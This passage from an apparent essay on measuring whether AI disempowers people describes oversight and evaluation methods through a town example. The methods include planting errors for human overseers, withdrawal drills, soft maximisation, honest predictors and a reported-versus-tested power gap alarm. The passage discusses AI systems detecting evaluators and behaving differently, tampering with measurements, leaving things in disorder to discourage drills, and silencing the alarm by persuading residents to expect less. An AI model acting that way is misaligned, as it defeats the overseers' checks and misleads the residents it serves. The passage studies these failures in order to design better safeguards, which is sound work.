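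Separate trials can also exaggerate what people could do together. If the clinic has three appointments a night, 50 testers who go on different nights will all see a doctor, but if they all go on the same night, only three will.

An AI that recognises testers could serve them better than everyone else. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems have begun to detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. As a precaution, the estimator could recruit testers after the event, for example by choosing residents who needed a doctor last month, paying them for their time, and reconstructing what happened. The AI would then have had no testers to recognise, but this method covers only goals that people already had.

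### Planting errors for an overseer to catch

Many towns would put a person in charge of checking the AI's decisions. She believes she can stop a bad decision, and the simplest way to test whether she can is to send her some bad ones. The forum post proposes this test to find out whether overseers are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions.

Suppose the AI decides who gets home repairs, and the estimator plants 20 clearly wrong refusals among its decisions. If the overseer flags 15 of them, her catch rate is 75 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent. The estimator must also count the correct decisions she flags, because an overseer who flags everything will catch every planted error.

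Planting errors creates extra work because somebody has to withdraw each false refusal before it reaches a resident, and the overseer spends time on cases that don't exist. If she knows about the test, she may also pay closer attention while it lasts. This helps if the planting continues indefinitely, but it would make a single test overstate how well she normally works.

A comment below *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a larger problem with planted errors. They mostly test failures that somebody expected and could easily construct, and they don't test how the institution around the overseer responds. Her employer may be unwilling to act for fear of liability, or may act too slowly. If she flags 75 per cent of the wrong refusals but the town reverses only 40 per cent of the flagged ones in time, her chance of stopping a wrong refusal is 30 per cent. To distinguish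 a working reject button from a sham one, the test therefore has to follow each flag until the decision changes or it is too late to repair the harm.

### Withdrawing the AI for a while

In a withdrawal drill, the estimator switches the AI off for a planned period and repeats the trials. Unlike an outage, a drill lets the estimator measure people's power beforehand and keep help on standby. It is also the nearest practical equivalent to Lukes's suggestion to watch what people do when the pressure on them weakens.

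People go without services during a drill, and some could come to harm. A town could limit this by switching the AI off for a tenth of its streets at a time. But those residents could get lifts from neighbours who still have their buses, so the drill would make life without the AI look easier than it would be if the whole town lost it. A town-wide drill avoids this problem but disrupts services on ten times as many streets at once.

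A short drill mostly tests what people have in reserve. Residents with a full fridge and a bicycle can manage for a weekend, but that shows little about how they would manage in the third month. If the AI knows about the drill, it might prepare by completing repairs early, or it might leave things in disorder so that nobody wants another drill. This kind of drill also can't show what would happen if the AI worked against people, because it only tests life without the AI.

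Researchers also disagree about what a bad result means. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, citing people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. On their definition, such a person isn't disempowered as long as she still understands her situation and acts on her values. A drill that switched off GPS would show a large loss. Both can be right, because the drill measures what she could fall back on. Most people would accept a poor fallback more readily for navigation than for medical care.

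A bad drill result can even weaken the case for keeping alternatives. The earlier example assumed a 10 per cent chance that the AI fails. Keeping the old bus line and clinic gave a resident a long-term figure of 2.4 bits, compared with 2.2 if the AI replaced them, on the assumption that she would have 2 bits without the AI. If a drill shows that the old services have decayed and would leave her with only 1 bit, keeping them gives 2.26 bits and replacing them gives 2.23. The AI then has almost no reason to keep funding them unless its options include repairing them.

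### Calculating from a world model

No town can test every option, so an AI that estimates power will have to calculate most of it. The AI will call the result actual or effective power, but it will mean power according to its own world model. If that model leaves out the shutoff, the AI will conclude that a resident actually has 3 bits of power.

The errors are unlikely to cancel out. If an AI compares ten actions that would each actually leave people with 2 bits, and its estimates are right on average but typically off by half a bit, the highest estimate will average about 2.8 bits. An AI that picks that action will overestimate people's power by nearly 0.8 bits on average, even though its model is unbiased. If developers also train the model in a way that rewards high estimates of power, the model itself will become biased towards high estimates, which is the "wishful thinking" that Heitzig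 and Potham warn about.

Heitzig and Potham's partial answers include soft maximisation. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r·Q), where Q is the long-term human power it expects from the action, in bits, and β_r sets how strongly it favours actions with higher Q. Heitzig and Potham want β_r to balance the risk of taking actions that the measure correctly identifies as disempowering against the risk of taking actions that only seem empowering because of a model error or an aspect of power that the measure omits.

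The protection depends on the size of the error. Suppose the AI has ten actions. It correctly rates nine of them at 2.5 bits but overrates the tenth, which would leave people with 0 bits. The table shows how often it chooses the tenth action.

| How strongly the AI maximises | It rates the bad action at 3 bits | It rates the bad action at 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| β_r = 1 | 14% | 56% |
| β_r = 5 | 39% | over 99.9% |
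| Always takes the highest estimate | 100% | 100% |

Soft maximisation is a reasonable defence against small errors but a weak one against the large errors that wishful thinking can produce. It also has a drawback when the model is right, because the AI chooses an action that really gives 3 bits just as rarely as one that only appears to. For Heitzig and Potham, another benefit is that a softly maximising AI sometimes explores, which can improve its world model. In their grid experiment they raised β_r from 1 to 5 during training.

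### Asking a separate predictor

The forecasts could instead come from a system whose training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues propose such a predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. A separate program decides what to do with the predictions, following written rules that people can audit.

Part of this design closely fits the problem of reported options, because the data would mark most sources as things that somebody said. "A resident said she can see a doctor at night" would be recorded as a fact about the resident, and the predictor would have to infer separately whether she can see a doctor at night. If many residents shared a false belief, the predictor would have to explain their reports, perhaps by the wording of a menu, and wouldn't automatically treat the belief as true.

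Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They specify what the marking of sources must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their safety result covers dangerous behaviour that would take many coordinated errors, but not honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. They also require that nobody has selected the data to mislead. If all the records about the town come from the company's app, an honest predictor could still conclude that the services are secure. The predictor might also have knowledge that it can't put into words, which they say they have only partly addressed.

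Heitzig and Potham cite this work when discussing the related problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict. If the AI announces that few people will join a car-sharing scheme, few people will join. Heitzig and Potham suggest that *counterfactual* queries, or questions about what would happen if nobody learned the answer, might help. Such queries would stop a system from choosing its forecasts for their effects, but they wouldn't correct a world model that is wrong about the shutoff.

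Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, doubts that the simple version of such a query, which asks what would happen if nobody learned the answer, is the right one. Once someone reads the answer, that condition is false, so the forecast doesn't describe their actual situation. The query could instead ask for a forecast that stays true after people hear it, but several forecasts may qualify. He gives the example of a start-up whose chance of success becomes 10 per cent if the forecast is 10 per cent, and 90 per cent if the forecast is 90 per cent. A system that chooses between these forecasts thereby sets the start-up's chance of success.

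He proposes reporting a range, which the system chooses by finding the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly the results people would bring about by acting on any part of it. He proves that such a set always exists. In a simple case, where a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would settle on.

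For the car-sharing scheme, this method gives a wide estimate of power that reflects the uncertainty. Suppose a resident has a 40 per cent chance of reaching each of four places by shared car if nobody makes a forecast, but repeated forecasts would discourage people until the chance settled at 10 per cent. The system reports a range of 10 to 40 per cent. Counting her present situation as one goal already reached, her power is between log₂(1 + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.06 bits and log₂(1 + 4 × 0.4²) = 0.71 bits. Someone still has to decide which end of the range to act on, and scoring an AI on the upper end could lead it to overstate her power.

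### Tampering with the measurements

Using several measurements instead of one may not help if an AI interferes with all of them, so that each shows a good result that hasn't occurred. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* and built four text datasets for testing ways to detect it.

One set consists of short computer programs in which a vault holds a diamond. A robber and a protector act on the vault, and three measurements check whether its contents are shiny enough, hard enough and described as a diamond. In a genuine positive, all three measurements are positive because the diamond is there. In a *fake positive*, the robber has taken the diamond, but a hard rock passes the hardness measurement and altered code makes the other two positive.

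In the trusted training set, which people understand well, the measurements always match the truth. In the larger untrusted set they sometimes don't, and nobody can say when. A detector trained on the trusted set can learn to recognise either that the diamond is there or that all three measurements are positive, because both fit every trusted example. In the untrusted training examples, 40 per cent were real positives and 10 per cent were fake ones, so anyone who trusted three positive measurements would be wrong one time in five.

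The hope was that an AI able to predict the measurements would represent the two cases differently internally, and that a detector could use this difference. The techniques Roger and colleagues tried did better than simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance. These results are weak evidence of how well detection would work today, because the models date from 2023 and the researchers wrote the tampering in by hand instead of letting an AI learn it.

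The town has the same problem. Survey answers, complaint counts and usage records may all look good because residents can see a doctor, or because the AI writes the menu, handles the complaints and keeps the records. A few trials that people run and record without the AI would add much more evidence than a fourth measurement that passes through it, and they could serve as the trusted set. The trials would have to include unusual cases, since a detector trained only on easy ones may learn the wrong pattern.

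### The gap as an alarm

An estimator that has both survey answers and trial results can subtract the power residents have in trials from the power they report. A positive gap may mean that something is misleading them. The gap is 2 bits for the woman whose buttons all do the same thing and 1 bit for the woman with two swapped labels. It is 0 for the woman who knows of only one button, so an alarm based on the gap would not go off for her. It is −2 bits for the woman who doubts buttons that work.

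The alarm is reliable only with enough data. If 90 per cent of 50 residents say they could see a doctor at night, and 70 per cent of another 50 succeed when they try, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error and probably isn't chance. With ten people in each group, the same difference would be only about 1.2 times its standard error. The estimator should also compare the gap with its size before the AI was introduced, since people who have little control tend to overestimate it even without an AI. And it should look at individuals or small groups, because one resident's overconfidence and another's pessimism cancel out in an average.

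Changes over time are hard to interpret if the respondents change too. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback on Claude between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, in which users gave feedback, or in how much users trusted AI. Surveying and testing the same residents every year would rule out a change in respondents as an explanation.

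The more serious weakness is that an AI can silence the alarm without giving anyone more power:

| What happens in the town | Reported power | Tested power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents have eight secure services | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| The company gains the power to shut them off | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The AI makes the services secure again | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| The AI instead persuades residents to expect less | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

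The last two rows get the same score for the gap between perceived and actual options, and persuading people is usually easier than breaking up a company's control. In this case, the persuasion is truthful. Telling residents about the shutoff is better than deceiving them, since they can then complain or make other plans, but it should be only the first step in the repair.

An AI could also keep the gap at zero while people lose options. If it announces each closure a month in advance and explains that the service was never very reliable, reported and tested power will fall together from 3 bits to 0 without setting off the alarm. It could even make people too pessimistic. A resident who no longer believes that the clinic will see her may stop calling, and in the next trial she will fail to reach an available doctor. The gap will still be zero because her belief was self-fulfilling.

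Penalising negative gaps as well would discourage needless pessimism at first, but not once the pessimism had lowered people's tested power. A better safeguard is to track the level of tested power as well as the gap, using a list of goals drawn up before the AI arrived. If residents could reach eight places then and can reach three now, the measure will show the decline even if they accept it. People should also keep the alarm out of the AI's training score and use it only to decide what to investigate, because otherwise the AI would have a reason to silence it.

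A fixed list of goals will slowly go out of date, and somebody will have to add goals that nobody had thought of. The residents are the obvious people to ask, but they may not mention things they have stopped expecting. Newcomers and people from the next town could suggest goals too, since they haven't learned to leave those things out.
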